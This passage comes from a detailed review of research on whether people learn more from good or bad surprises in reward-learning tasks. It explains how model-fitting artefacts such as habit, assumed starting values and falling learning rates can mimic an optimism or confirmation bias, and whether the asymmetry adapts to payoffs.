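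A general preference for good news does not easily explain the reversal. The reversal also appeared in simple choices. In *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues went back to 255 participants from the earlier work and found that they were more likely to repeat a choice after a loss if they blamed the hidden character for the loss. The effect was small (0.19 standard deviations).

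Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues also scanned the brains of 31 people during four blocks of 30 choices. They told them that the character would intervene on 30% of trials, and asked after each outcome whether it had intervened. For a mine that seems to pay half the time, the formula above gives a ratio of about 1.9 in the bandit's territory and the inverse of that in the tycoon's.

The model that best fitted the choices used Bayes' rule, with the frequency of interventions taken from each participant's own answers. It had an 82% probability of being the most common model among people like these. The probability was 17% for a Bayesian model that used the true frequency of 30%, and 0.1% for a model with four freely fitted learning rates. The participants seem to have reasoned much as Bayes' rule requires, but they assumed a different frequency of interventions from the one the experimenters had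 told them.

Participants also blamed the character for losses more often than they credited it with wins. A rational player would do the same, although it looks self-serving. The better mine seldom fails by itself, so the character is more likely to have caused a loss there than a win. If she chooses that mine three times in four, the bandit causes 52% of her losses in his territory, while the tycoon causes 42% of her wins in his.

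Older evidence for a real tilt does not depend on which option people chose. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), participants were most likely to infer that another person had influenced a gamble when they lost it. Someone who brings that suspicion to an ordinary bandit task, where nobody interferes, will learn more from wins than from losses, and her beliefs will drift upwards (second row of the table above).

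Suspicion of this kind does not always produce optimism. *The influence of exposure to early-life adversity on agency-modulated reinforcement learning* (2025) used the mining task with 170 adults, who thought a character had intervened on 47% of trials when the true figure was 30%. They too blamed the characters more for losses than for wins. Yet across all the territories they learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, mostly because they learned so much from rocks in the tycoon's territory. Not everyone used the story about the characters, either. The Bayesian model fitted 97 participants best, but a fixed pair of learning rates fitted another 72 better, and those 72 chose less accurately.

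A learner can understand the hidden cause and still leave it out of her updates. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave a version of the game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. Children under 13 mostly blamed the robber for rocks and credited the millionaire with gold, as they should. But a model with a single learning rate that ignored both characters described their choices best.

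In this version, the better mine gave gold 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the robber cut these rates to about 56% and 11%. A learner who ignores the robber still ranks the mines correctly on average, but each theft from the better mine is a large disappointment. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, such a learner chose the better mine less reliably in the robber's territory than in the millionaire's. The younger participants also learned best in the millionaire's territory.

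### Mistaken beliefs about skill and about sources

The false premise can also be about oneself. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), people had 0.8 seconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. In some stretches of the game, success depended on hitting close to the centre, and in others it was random. After each hit, players said which kind of stretch they thought they were in.

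Successes came on 56% of trials in the skill stretches and 50% in the random ones, so a success alone should raise the probability of "skill" only from 0.50 to 0.53. Most of the evidence came from whether the feedback matched the hit. The 51 players in the main analysis answered "skill" significantly more often after successes than after failures, so they were worse at recognising skill stretches after a failure and random stretches after a success.

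Using their model, Okamoto and colleagues attributed this partly to a distorted sense of ability and partly to a stronger response to positive feedback in the skill condition. The distorted sense of ability can do a lot of harm on its own. A player who overrates her aim expects a mediocre hit to succeed, so when it fails, she concludes that the game must be random. Her inference is valid, but it leads her to dismiss the evidence that her aim was poor, so she keeps overrating it.

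Other cases are harder to excuse as the result of a mistaken premise. Vidal-Perez and colleagues (2025) had people learn about bandits (options with uncertain rewards) from sources that sometimes lied about whether a choice had brought a reward. If a source lies equally often in both directions, its good and bad reports deserve equal weight. But disinformation increased participants' positivity bias on a normalised measure, and in one experiment they learned from sources they knew to be completely unreliable.

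### When wins and losses predict different amounts

Good and bad outcomes can also differ in how well they predict future outcomes. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, Pulcu and Browning (2017) asked 30 people to choose between two shapes, A and B, in three blocks of 80 trials. On every trial, one shape carried a 15 pence win and one, chosen independently, carried a 15 pence loss, so a single shape could carry both.

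The likely positions of both outcomes kept changing in the first block, but only one did in each of the other two. The chance that the changeable outcome was under shape A switched between 15% and 85% every 14 to 30 trials, while the chance for the stable outcome stayed at 50%. A stable outcome's position therefore doesn't help predict its next position, so the ideal learning rate for it is zero. But if a changeable win has just appeared under A, the chance that the next one will be there too rises from 50% to about 72%.

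Participants had a higher learning rate for wins than for losses when the wins were changeable, and a higher learning rate for losses when the losses were changeable. The noise in their choices did not differ between the blocks. In a further experiment, Pulcu and Browning varied how strongly the shapes predicted the outcomes while keeping the amount of change constant. This did not affect the learning rates, which suggests that people were reacting to change itself.

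These learning rates differ somewhat from α+ and α− in the earlier sections, because the rate for wins applies to everything the learner finds out about where the win is. If she picks A and the win turns out to be under B, she learns from this bad surprise at the rate for wins. The experiment therefore shows that people give more weight to the more informative kind of event, but it doesn't show that they give more weight to pleasant surprises.

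The learner has to judge correctly which outcomes are changing. If she thinks the shape more likely to bring a win keeps changing, when each shape really has a steady 50% chance, she will chase the last win. Its position is random, so chasing it will often lead her away from the shape that her experience of losses favours. Pulcu and Browning leave open whether what people learn about wins and losses in one task carries over to others. If it does, someone who has lived where only bad events were informative could go on learning mainly from bad news long after leaving.

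### Filling in what feedback leaves out

Sometimes the learner cannot tell whether an outcome was good or bad. Suppose a player believes that a machine wins 70% of the time, and one play gives her no feedback. Her best guess is 0.7 of a win, which is what she already expected, so her estimate should not change. If she counts the play as a full win because a win was more likely, her estimate will rise, and she will be more likely to count the next play without feedback as a win. Her beliefs will then drift, so she fails the test.

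Partial feedback can confirm a belief without any such error. Suppose the player sees the size of the stake but not whether she won or lost it. Stakes have averaged 5 points, so she values a machine that wins 70% of the time at 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = +2 points a play, and one that wins 30% of the time at −2. She then sees a stake of 10 points on each machine. She now expects larger stakes on both, so the machine she likes goes up in value and the one she dislikes goes down. An unusually small stake would move both values towards zero, so on average her beliefs do not drift.

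The preprint *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* (2025) reports an experiment with ambiguous feedback, in which participants learned the size of an outcome but not whether it was a gain or a loss. A Bayesian model that inferred this from prior beliefs explained their choices and stated beliefs better than a more traditional learning model. More optimistic participants interpreted the ambiguous outcomes more favorably.

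It is less certain whether this filling-in helps people learn. Rahul Bhui's 2022 conference abstract for the project proposed that it speeds up learning, and the 2025 preprint suggests that it may enhance learning. The latest version, *Ambiguity and confirmatory reward learning*, makes the narrower claim that confirmatory learning can arise from inference under ambiguity. The link with optimism does not settle the question either, because Bayes' rule works from whatever prior the learner has, and an optimist whose prior is too high will fill in too many gains.

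The learner must also be right about why feedback is missing. Suppose a machine pays on half of all plays and its owner hides half of the losses. Two thirds of the outcomes the learner sees are wins. If she fills in each hidden outcome with what she already expects, her estimate of the chance of winning will settle at 0.67 instead of 0.5, because every hidden outcome was a loss and she didn't count it as one.

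## How the asymmetry is measured, and how the measurement can mislead

Researchers cannot observe learning rates, so they record each choice a person makes and its outcome, then find the learning rates that would make those choices most likely. Most of the evidence that people learn more from good surprises than bad ones in bandit tasks comes from this procedure.

### From choices to learning rates

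Suppose a researcher's records show that a commuter took bus A and got a seat, took it the next morning and had to stand, and took it again on the third. To test whether she learns at a rate of 0.3 from good news and 0.1 from bad, the researcher starts both buses at 0.5, sets β to 5 and runs the learning rule on the outcomes she saw. Bus A's value goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.585, so the softmax rule gives her a 50%, 68% and 60% chance of taking it on the three mornings. The product of these chances, 0.205, is the likelihood of her choices under those learning rates. With a single rate of 0.2, the chances are 50%, 62% and 48%, and the likelihood is 0.148.

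The unequal rates fit better because she stayed with bus A after a disappointment. If she had switched to bus B on the third morning, the single rate would have fitted better, with a likelihood of 0.16 against 0.13.

Three choices are far too few, so experiments usually collect about 100 to 700 from each person. A computer searches for the values of α+, α− and β that give the highest likelihood. Because the product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, researchers add the logarithms instead and reverse the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and a lower NLL means a better fit.

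A model with two learning rates can never fit worse than a model with one, since the two rates can be equal. Researchers therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = 2 × NLL + m ln(n)

Here m is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of choices, and the model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 96 choices, a second learning rate must lower the NLL by at least 2.3 to be worth including.

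Researchers also simulate learners with known learning rates and check that the fit recovers those rates. But this check, called parameter recovery, only shows that the method works on learners of the kind the model describes. If the commuter stays with bus A after a bad morning for a reason the model leaves out, the fit can account for her choice only by raising α+ or lowering α−.

### A learning rate that falls

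A Bayesian learner stays loyal for a reason of this kind, because her learning rate falls. The rate of 1/(n + 3) follows from her flat-prior estimate, V = (s + 1)/(n + 2). The top of that fraction equals (n + 2)V, and the next outcome r adds r to the top and 1 to the bottom:

New V = [(n + 2)V + r] / (n + 3) = V + (r − V)/(n + 3)

Godara simulated learners who update this way and always choose the better-looking option, then fitted the usual model with constant learning rates to their choices. The fit showed the confirmation pattern, although the learners had no bias.

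To see why, suppose the commuter has checked both buses for a seat on 20 mornings, and found one on bus A 12 times and on bus B 8 times. As a Bayesian, she values them at 0.59 and 0.41. The next morning bus A is full and bus B has a seat. Her learning rate is now 1/23, so the values move only to 0.57 and 0.43, and she stays with bus A. With a constant rate of 0.2, the values would move to 0.47 and 0.53, and she would switch.

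A constant rate of 0.04 would explain why she stayed, but it would be much too slow for the first few mornings, when her actual rates were 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. A model with constant rates can come close to both behaviours if it learns quickly from news that supports her choice and slowly from news against it. For example, a rate of 0.05 for news against her choice would put the buses at 0.56 and 0.44, almost the same as the Bayesian values.

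Godara shows more generally that when two options give rewards equally often, a confirmation pattern and a falling learning rate both reduce switching. The confirmation pattern keeps the options' estimated values far apart. With a falling learning rate, chance pushes the values apart early on, and later outcomes change them too little to bring them back together quickly. The same caution applies to meta-trained agents, networks that learn bandit tasks almost optimally, because a near-optimal learner in a stable task also learns less from each new outcome.

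Godara then compared the models on human data from Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, in which 20 people saw the outcomes of both options:

| Model | Fitted parameters | Mean NLL | Mean BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 9.5 | 22.1 |
| Confirmation pattern | 3 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
| One constant rate | 2 | 9.1 | 24.6 |
| Four constant rates | 5 | 6.1 | 28.2 |

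The Bayesian model had the lowest mean BIC and was the best fit for more participants than any other model. But Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, because there is no single right way to penalise complexity, and a model with both a bias and a falling learning rate might fit even better.

The confirmation model predicted the choices better and lost only because BIC penalized its two extra parameters. The BIC figures in the table imply that n was 24, although each participant made 192 choices. The advantage in fit grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. If the confirmation model kept the same advantage per choice, it would win with 48 choices. The comparison makes a falling rate a serious alternative explanation but is weak evidence that it is the better one.

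Godara proposes a more direct test, which relies on the two kinds of learner ending up with different values. After the main task, the researcher trains the person separately on a third option, then offers a choice between it and one of the old ones. Suppose buses A and B both have a seat on half of all mornings, and the commuter has mostly rejected bus B. A Bayesian will value bus B at about 0.5, and a learner with the confirmation pattern and k = 3 will value it at about 0.25. If a new bus has a seat on 40% of mornings, the Bayesian should prefer bus B and the biased learner should prefer the new bus.

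The test would work less well with the bus she usually takes. The biased learner overvalues that bus at 0.75, but she may also overvalue the new one as she learns about it. If the new bus has a seat on 60% of mornings, she could come to value it at 0.82, and both learners would choose it.

### Repeating a choice out of habit

The commuter may also take bus A simply because she took it yesterday. Researchers model this tendency, called perseveration, by giving each option a trace C that rises when a person chooses it and fades when she doesn't:

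C ← C + τ(1 − C) for the chosen option

C ← C − τC for the other option

The parameter τ sets how quickly old choices fade. The softmax rule then adds φ times the gap between the traces to β times the gap between the values. Suppose the even-handed commuter in the three-morning example has τ = 0.3 and φ = 1. Her chances of taking bus A are now 50%, 69% and 60%, almost the same as the optimist's 50%, 68% and 60%, so three mornings of choices are too few to tell the two commuters apart.

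Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that when learners weigh good and bad news equally but tend to repeat past choices, fitting a model that omits this habit produces unequal learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this. They also found that when learners have unequal rates and no habit, fitting a model that includes the habit but assumes equal rates produces a false sign of habit. They therefore used a hybrid model that allows for both unequal rates and habit.

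They had 143 people do an online version of the 2017 experiment with both partial and full feedback. When they fitted the model without a trace, they found the usual bias under both kinds of feedback. The bias also appeared when the trace covered only the latest choice, as in Palminteri and colleagues' model of perseveration. When the trace could fade gradually, the bias was no longer significant under either kind of feedback.

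The hybrid model also removed the positivity bias from the 2017 data with partial feedback. With full feedback, a weaker confirmation pattern remained (p = 0.03), though Sugawara and Katahira concluded that habit mainly governed the choices. However, when Yael Niv and colleagues had 16 people choose among options that differed in risk, participants learned more from bad surprises than from good ones, and this result hardly changed when the model included a habit.

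*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that the bias is real, based on a reanalysis of nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding gradual perseveration to the model reduced the estimated bias, but the estimate stayed significantly above zero in most of the experiments and in the pooled data. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* cites similar results across tasks and species as further support. That consistency is weaker support than it seems, because the same fitting error would recur wherever learners repeat their choices.

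The 2023 defence depends on whether the hybrid model correctly separates habit from unequal learning. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, tested this on ten experiments from the same four studies. They fitted each participant's choices with a model that has a habit but learns equally from good and bad news. They then simulated that model 1,001 times and fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices. The fits showed a learning bias in nearly every experiment, although none of the simulated learners had one.

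Part of the false bias came from a common fitting method, which adds a prior that favours small values of φ. This limits how much repetition the model can attribute to habit, so it attributes the rest to unequal learning rates. Without the prior, the false bias was smaller but still there. In simulations of one common task, it disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, many times more than people make in these experiments.

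Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared each experiment's estimated bias with the false biases from its simulated learners. When they measured the bias as the difference between the two learning rates, it was larger than habit could explain in 5 of the 10 experiments, while the usual method found a bias in 6. When they divided that difference by the sum of the rates, the count fell from 8 under the usual method to 4. But the bias in the pooled data was still clear on both measures (p < 0.001), and a revised version of *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* keeps this conclusion.

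This is the best evidence so far that habit does not explain the whole bias. It does not rule out the other explanations, because the simulated learners had constant learning rates. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list falling learning rates among the other processes that could make people repeat their choices.

### What the person expected at the start

To run the learning rule, a researcher must also assume what the person expected before the first choice, and a wrong assumption can make an even-handed learner look biased. Suppose the commuter learns at a rate of 0.2 from both good and bad news and initially expects a 0.2 chance of a seat on either bus, but the researcher assumes she expects 0.5. If she gets a seat on bus A, she raises its value to 0.36, which is 0.16 above bus B. Starting from 0.5, the model needs an α+ of 0.32 to produce the same gap. If she stands, she lowers bus A's value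 by 0.04, which the model can match only with an α− of 0.08. She therefore appears to learn four times as fast from good news as from bad.

If she really started at 0.8, she would look pessimistic by the same factor. Many researchers assume that people start halfway between the possible outcomes. Others, including Samuel Gershman, have assumed that they start at zero, which can make people who expect to win something falsely appear pessimistic.

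Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, estimated each person's starting value from their choices. They analysed 27 people who chose between options with fixed chances and 29 who chose between options whose chances drifted. When the options could pay money or nothing, the researchers found no significant asymmetry in either experiment using a model with a starting value of 0.5. When they estimated the starting value instead, they found that people learned more from bad surprises than from good ones. The same was true when people could lose money, or could either win or lose it.

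In the tasks with only gains, the estimated starting values averaged just 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.01 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. People are unlikely to have come to a paid experiment expecting almost nothing. In the model, a low starting value also makes people repeat their choices, because the estimated value of the first option to pay rises well above that of the option they have hardly tried. When both options paid 75% of the time, people with lower estimated starting values did stick more to one option (r = −0.60).

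Ni and colleagues' models did not account for perseveration, the habit of repeating earlier choices. Some of what looks like a low expectation may therefore be perseveration, which makes the negativity bias they found less certain. Their comparisons between people are more secure, because the learning rates from the two methods correlated at 0.82 to 0.96.

Better performance with gains than with losses is not evidence of unequal learning rates either. People are better at learning which of two options wins more often than at learning which loses more often, and *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?* reports that a standard model with equal learning rates reproduces this. One likely reason is that a learner who initially values both options at zero and finds one that wins 80% of the time will keep choosing it, so her estimate of its value rises far above her estimate of the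 other's. With losses, she drops an option as soon as it looks slightly worse, so she never learns how bad it is and the gap between her estimates stays small.

### When unchosen options lose value

Low expectations can also affect choices later in a task. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, by Corey Zhou, Dalin Guo and Angela Yu, proposes that people act as if an option's chance of reward might change at any time. When a person does not see an option's outcomes, her estimate for it moves back towards what she expects of options in general. In the data they analysed, this general expectation averaged 0.19, while the true average was 0.5. People also behaved as if each option had an 8% chance of changing on every trial.

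With these figures, the value the commuter gives a bus falls from 0.5 to 0.32 after ten mornings without taking it. She then keeps taking the other bus even if it is no better than she expected. Her choices make her look optimistic about the bus she takes, but they result from pessimism about the one she skips.

The devaluation model fitted better than the model with two learning rates, with a mean BIC of 91.0 against 99.1, and it had the better score for 40 of the 49 participants. Zhou, Guo and Yu also simulated learners who devalue unchosen options and fitted the two-rate model to their choices. The fitted rates averaged 0.34 for good news and 0.11 for bad, a spurious ratio of about 3 to 1.

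This explanation depends on partial feedback. Under full feedback, people keep seeing what the rejected option pays, so their estimate of its value should not fade. In *Tracking what matters* (Agrawal and Shenoy, 2021), the devaluation model fitted better than the two-rate model in six of eight data sets with partial feedback, but worse than the confirmation model in all three with full feedback. On the 2017 data, its NLL was 82.5, against 69.6 for the confirmation model. Devaluation may therefore explain much of the apparent positivity bias under partial feedback, but it cannot explain the confirmation pattern under full feedback.

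Agrawal and Shenoy's own model fitted slightly better than the confirmation model in all three full-feedback data sets. In their model, a person estimates only which option seems better and by how much, instead of keeping a separate value for each. When both options pay the same, she becomes more confident in the one she chose. She also changes her estimate more after evidence for her choice than after evidence against it. The model therefore keeps a form of the confirmation pattern without assuming that people overestimate rewards.

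### Designs that separate the explanations

Some behaviour that suggests unequal learning can also come from habit. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, both biased learners and even-handed learners with a habit of repeating their choices came to prefer one of two equally good options. Both were also slow to adapt when a good and a bad option swapped places.

Katahira proposed a test that does not require fitting a learning rule. When someone has chosen the same option twice in a row, the test measures how the two outcomes together affect whether they choose it again. If good news has the higher learning rate, the first outcome should have less influence when the second choice was rewarded. Sugawara and Katahira found no sign of this in their online data. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that habit alone can produce the same pattern in a stable task, so a positive result there would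 be weak evidence that people learn more from good news.

A choice between a safe and a risky option with the same average reward is more informative, because optimistic learning pushes people towards the risky option and habit towards the safe one. But in the simulations, learners preferred the risky option only when their bias was stronger than people's usually is. Someone who simply enjoys risk would also choose the risky option.

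Confidence reports offer evidence beyond people's choices. *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes* (2023) proposes that people are overconfident in these tasks because of how they learn. A habit of repeating choices does not change an option's value in the model, so it gives a person no obvious reason to overestimate her chance of being right. But devaluing the unchosen option could also make her overconfident, so confidence reports are most useful when she sees both outcomes.

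Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task designed to separate unequal learning from both habit and a taste for risk. Two of its four options have an average reward of 2, and the other two have an average of 1. At each average, one option is variable, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the learning phase, which gives full feedback, the variable high-reward option is paired with the steadier low-reward one, and the steadier high-reward option with the variable low-reward one. People then choose, without further feedback, between the two high-reward options and between the two low-reward ones.

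Suppose a learner with the confirmation pattern and k = 3 always took the higher-paying option during the first stage. She would come to value the variable high-paying option at about 2.44 and the steady one at 2.22, because she gives extra weight to good outcomes from options she chose. She also gives extra weight to bad outcomes from options she rejected, so she would value the variable low-paying option at 0.56 and the steady one at 0.78. In the second stage, she should therefore pick the variable option from the high-paying pair and the steady one from the low-paying pair. Someone who likes risk should pick the variable option both times. An even-handed learner with a habit should have no preference in either, because she will have chosen the two options in each pair about equally often. A falling learning rate should not create a preference either, since it applies equally to good and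 bad surprises.

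## People learning from rewards: does the asymmetry follow the payoffs?

If people learned more from good news only when this earned them more reward, they would do so when rewards are scarce and learn more from bad news when rewards are common. They would also give disappointments more weight when the better option keeps changing. Researchers can test this with bandit tasks, where they set the chances of reward. Habit and wrong starting values can distort the learning rates estimated from any one task, so the most useful experiments compare the same people across tasks where different asymmetries earn the most reward.

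### Learning from wins and disappointments

In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017), 50 people chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols while in a brain scanner. Each symbol had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying €0.50 and otherwise paid nothing. In two of the four pairs, one symbol had a 75% chance and the other a 25% chance. In the third pair both had a 75% chance, and in the fourth both had a 25% chance. People chose from each pair 24 times and saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose.

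On average, α+ was 0.36 and α− was 0.22, a ratio of 1.6. Another 35 people then did the task, but lost €0.50 whenever they failed to win. Their α+ was 0.45 and their α− was 0.18, a ratio of 2.5. The asymmetry was larger with real losses, but it should have been smaller if people had learned little from disappointments only because getting nothing is a mild outcome.

These averages combine two kinds of people. In the first experiment, after the penalty for extra parameters, a model with one learning rate fitted half of the participants better and a model with two rates fitted the other half better:

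| Better-fitting model | α+ | α− | Chose the better symbol (25% against 75%) | Chose their favourite (25% against 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate (25 people) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 74% | 62% |
| Two learning rates (25 people) | 0.27 | 0.04 | 78% | 73% |

The optimists differed from the others in learning almost nothing from disappointments, not in responding more strongly to wins. They learned nearly 7 times as fast from wins as from disappointments, so their long-run values for a bad and a good symbol would be about 0.69 and 0.95, a gap half the true size. But they also chose with much less noise, which makes up for a narrower gap, and they found the better symbol as often as the even-handed group did.

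When both symbols paid 25% of the time, the optimists settled more firmly on a favourite. This lost them nothing, because the other symbol paid just as often. A habit of repeating choices would have the same effect, and *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (2024) argues that repetition can be the simpler explanation for such behaviour.

The scans give some further evidence. Activity in the striatum, a region that responds to reward, was more strongly related to prediction errors in the optimists than in the others, and this relation was stronger in people with a larger asymmetry (r = 0.43). But every win in this task was a good surprise and every failure to win was a bad one, so the optimists' brains may have responded differently to the money itself, as Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge.

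### Choosing for oneself

With partial feedback, people see only the outcome of the symbol they chose, so a win is both good news and news that they chose well. Palminteri and colleagues separated the two in a 2017 study with two groups of 20 people. The group with partial feedback learned more from good surprises than from bad ones (p = 0.03). The other group also saw what the rejected symbol would have paid. They too learned more from good surprises about the chosen symbol (p = 0.002), but they learned more from bad surprises about the rejected one (p < 0.001).

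In the full-feedback group, good and bad news had about the same effect when averaged over both symbols, so these people showed no general preference for good news. A model with one learning rate for confirming news and another for disconfirming news also had a better BIC than one with four separate rates (155 against 162). The confirmation pattern is a sturdier result than the asymmetry under partial feedback, because some of it remained when Sugawara and Katahira allowed for a gradually fading habit, while the asymmetry did not.

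If the pattern depends on having chosen well, it should disappear when someone else chooses. Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020), in *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, tested this in four experiments that mixed free choices with forced ones, in which participants had to take a given option. The confirmation pattern appeared only after free choices. It was the same whether people chose by acting or by not acting, so the bias seems to depend on making the decision rather than on the movement that carries it out.

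The commuter who learns at a rate of 0.3 from good news and 0.1 from bad comes to expect a seat on 75% of mornings, when the true figure is 50%. If her employer assigns her the same bus on half of the mornings, and she learns at a rate of 0.2 from both good and bad news on those mornings, her expectation settles at 62.5%, and it would settle closer to 50% if her employer assigned the bus more often.

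Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, found a related effect without relying on fitted learning rates. People chose freely from one set of options. With a second set, they had to take the option they were given, and the researchers replayed the sequence of choices and outcomes from the first set, so each free option had the same record as its forced counterpart. When people could later pick between the two, they preferred the free option, but only if it had won more often than it lost. A constant asymmetry should also have raised the value of the losing options, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

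According to École normale supérieure's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, the results of Chambon and colleagues would support the idea that people interpret events differently depending on how much control they think they have. The results may also explain conflicting evidence from an earlier study, in which people learned more from bad surprises. Lefebvre and colleagues point out that this study used Pavlovian conditioning, where a signal predicts an outcome and participants make no choices.

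### Scarce and plentiful rewards

In *Do learning rates adapt to the distribution of rewards?*, Samuel Gershman (2015) tested whether people adjust their asymmetry to how common rewards are, as they should under the best-ratio formula. Across four experiments, 166 people played bandits in poor blocks, where few choices were rewarded, and in rich blocks, where most were. The asymmetry hardly changed between the two, and in both, people mostly learned more from bad surprises than from good ones.

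This asymmetry is the reverse of the one in the optimistic results. Gershman suggested that the pessimism might reflect risk aversion, since a learner who gives extra weight to disappointments will undervalue uncertain options. A habit of repeating choices makes people look optimistic if the model leaves it out, so it cannot explain the pessimism.

The assumed starting value is a better candidate. Palminteri and colleagues assumed that people began halfway between winning and losing, whereas Gershman assumed that they began at zero. Suppose that an even-handed player with a learning rate of 0.2 really starts by valuing two machines at 0.5. She plays one of them twice, winning and then losing. Her value for it rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.48, slightly below her value for the untried machine, so she is a little more likely to switch.

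A model that starts both machines' values at zero cannot reproduce this. The win raises the first machine's value above zero, and the loss can at most bring it back level with the other's, and only if α− is 1. The estimate of α− therefore rises far above her true rate of 0.2, and she looks strongly pessimistic.

This error is probably larger in poor blocks. There, the player's estimate for a machine she has tried soon falls well below the 0.5 she still assigns to an untried one, so she has more reason to switch, and the model can fit that switching only with a high α−. People would then look most pessimistic in the blocks where adaptation should make them optimistic, and researchers could miss a real adjustment.

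However, assuming starting values of zero may be less wrong than it seems. Ni and colleagues also found pessimism when they estimated starting values from people's choices, and those estimates were very low, though habit may have lowered them. The direction of the asymmetry under partial feedback is therefore uncertain and depends on which of two hard-to-measure quantities a researcher leaves out.

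The two sides agree more on adaptation itself. Chambon and colleagues also varied how common rewards were, and found the same confirmation pattern whether rewards were rare or common. In their simulations, the learning rates estimated from people gave the best performance in both conditions. If people learn this way, they don't need to adjust to the reward rate.

Someone with plain optimism would also struggle to discover that it was losing her rewards. In the earlier example with two good buses, the optimistic commuter had a success rate of 85.5% and the pessimist 87.1%. She would need to try each way of learning for nearly 4,000 mornings before that difference reached two standard errors. A person can therefore learn almost nothing from a short block of a bandit task about whether her asymmetry suits the task.

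People seem to adjust their asymmetry in tasks designed so that its direction affects their payoffs. Nussenbaum, Velez and colleagues (2022), in *Flexibility in valenced reinforcement learning computations across development*, gave 142 people aged 8 to 25 two contexts. Learners did better in one by giving more weight to good surprises and in the other by giving more weight to bad ones. Participants of all ages shifted their asymmetry in the right direction. In an exploratory analysis, the shift was stronger in older participants.

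This is the most direct evidence that the asymmetry can follow the payoffs. A fixed preference for good news, a fixed habit, or a fixed error in the starting value would not easily produce this result, though an error whose size depends on the rewards, as in the zero-start example, could produce part of an apparent shift. The increase with age fits the idea that people must learn to make the adjustment.

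### When the better option changes

In Palminteri and colleagues' experiments, participants needed to pay more attention to disappointments with one pair of symbols than with the others. At first, one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, but the two swapped chances after 12 of the 24 choices. The participants' asymmetry was about as large for this pair as for the stable ones. In the full-feedback group, overall learning rates were even lower for this pair than for the pairs with stable chances of 75% and 25% (p = 0.007), although faster learning would have helped after the swap.

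The researchers offer some reasons for this. They mixed the changing pair in with the stable ones, where it made up only a quarter of the choices, and did not tell participants to watch for changes. Each changing pair also swapped only once, so by the time a participant could have noticed, there was little left to gain.

*Learning environment-specific learning rates* reports three experiments that gave people more chance to adapt. People visited two casinos in random order, and could recognise each by its picture, its place on the screen and the colour of its slot machines. In the stable casino, the same machine stayed better throughout a block. In the changing casino, one machine paid 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these odds swapped every 16 to 24 visits. The analyses included 36, 51 and 129 people, respectively.

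In all three experiments, people used higher learning rates in the changing casino, for both good and bad news. The probability that their rates were higher there was about 96% in the first experiment and more than 99% in the other two. The difference grew with practice. For bad news in the second experiment, the probability was 81% in the first block and 99.9% in the fourth, although every block had new machines. People also won more often in the last block than in the first.

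People mostly adjusted how fast they learned, rather than the balance between good and bad news. In the first experiment, the learning rates for good and bad news were similar on average, but individuals differed widely in which was higher. The third experiment ended with an unannounced block in which both casinos changed equally often. People still tended to learn faster from bad news in the casino that used to change more than in the other one (a probability of 91%), but not from good news (31%). They may have learned to treat disappointments there as a sign of change, which would be a small adjustment of the asymmetry. This evidence is tentative because the researchers doubled the planned sample after an inconclusive first result.

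The samples are also skewed towards people who adapt. The researchers excluded 57 of their 273 recruits for doing no better than chance in at least one casino, which likely removed anyone who failed badly to adjust to the changing casino.

*Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (2025) compared adolescents and adults in a stable and a changing setting. Both groups learned faster in the stable one, whereas an ideal learner would have learned faster in the changing one. Random choices can help when the options keep changing, because they lead a person to sample an option that may have improved. In the casino experiments, too, people chose more randomly in the changing casino. Some of people's adaptation may therefore come from how randomly they choose rather than how they learn.

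In Pulcu and Browning's experiment with wins and losses, people also adjusted how fast they learned. The paper's reviewers pointed out that people had tracked how informative two particular outcomes were, one of which happened to be pleasant, and that this is a narrower finding than separate estimates for good and bad events in general.

A learner that cannot adjust its asymmetry might still do well with a fixed one. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Isabelle Hoxha, Léo Sperber and Stefano Palminteri also let populations evolve across mixtures of tasks. Optimism evolved both in a mixture of all seven stable tasks and in a mixture of all nine changing ones. The three fastest-changing tasks had favoured pessimism on their own, but accuracy was higher in the other six, so those six had more influence on which learners survived.

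Habit had no such general advantage. In the changing tasks, selection always favoured the opposite tendency, an urge to switch that grows the longer a learner stays with one option. In the stable tasks, a tendency to repeat evolved reliably only in some cases, such as long or very easy ones. If people's stickiness after a reversal comes from habit, these simulations give it less support than they give optimism. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (*PNAS*, September 2025) covers only simulated learners, so it can show why a mild fixed optimism might be useful but not whether people have it for that reason.

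### What the asymmetry cost

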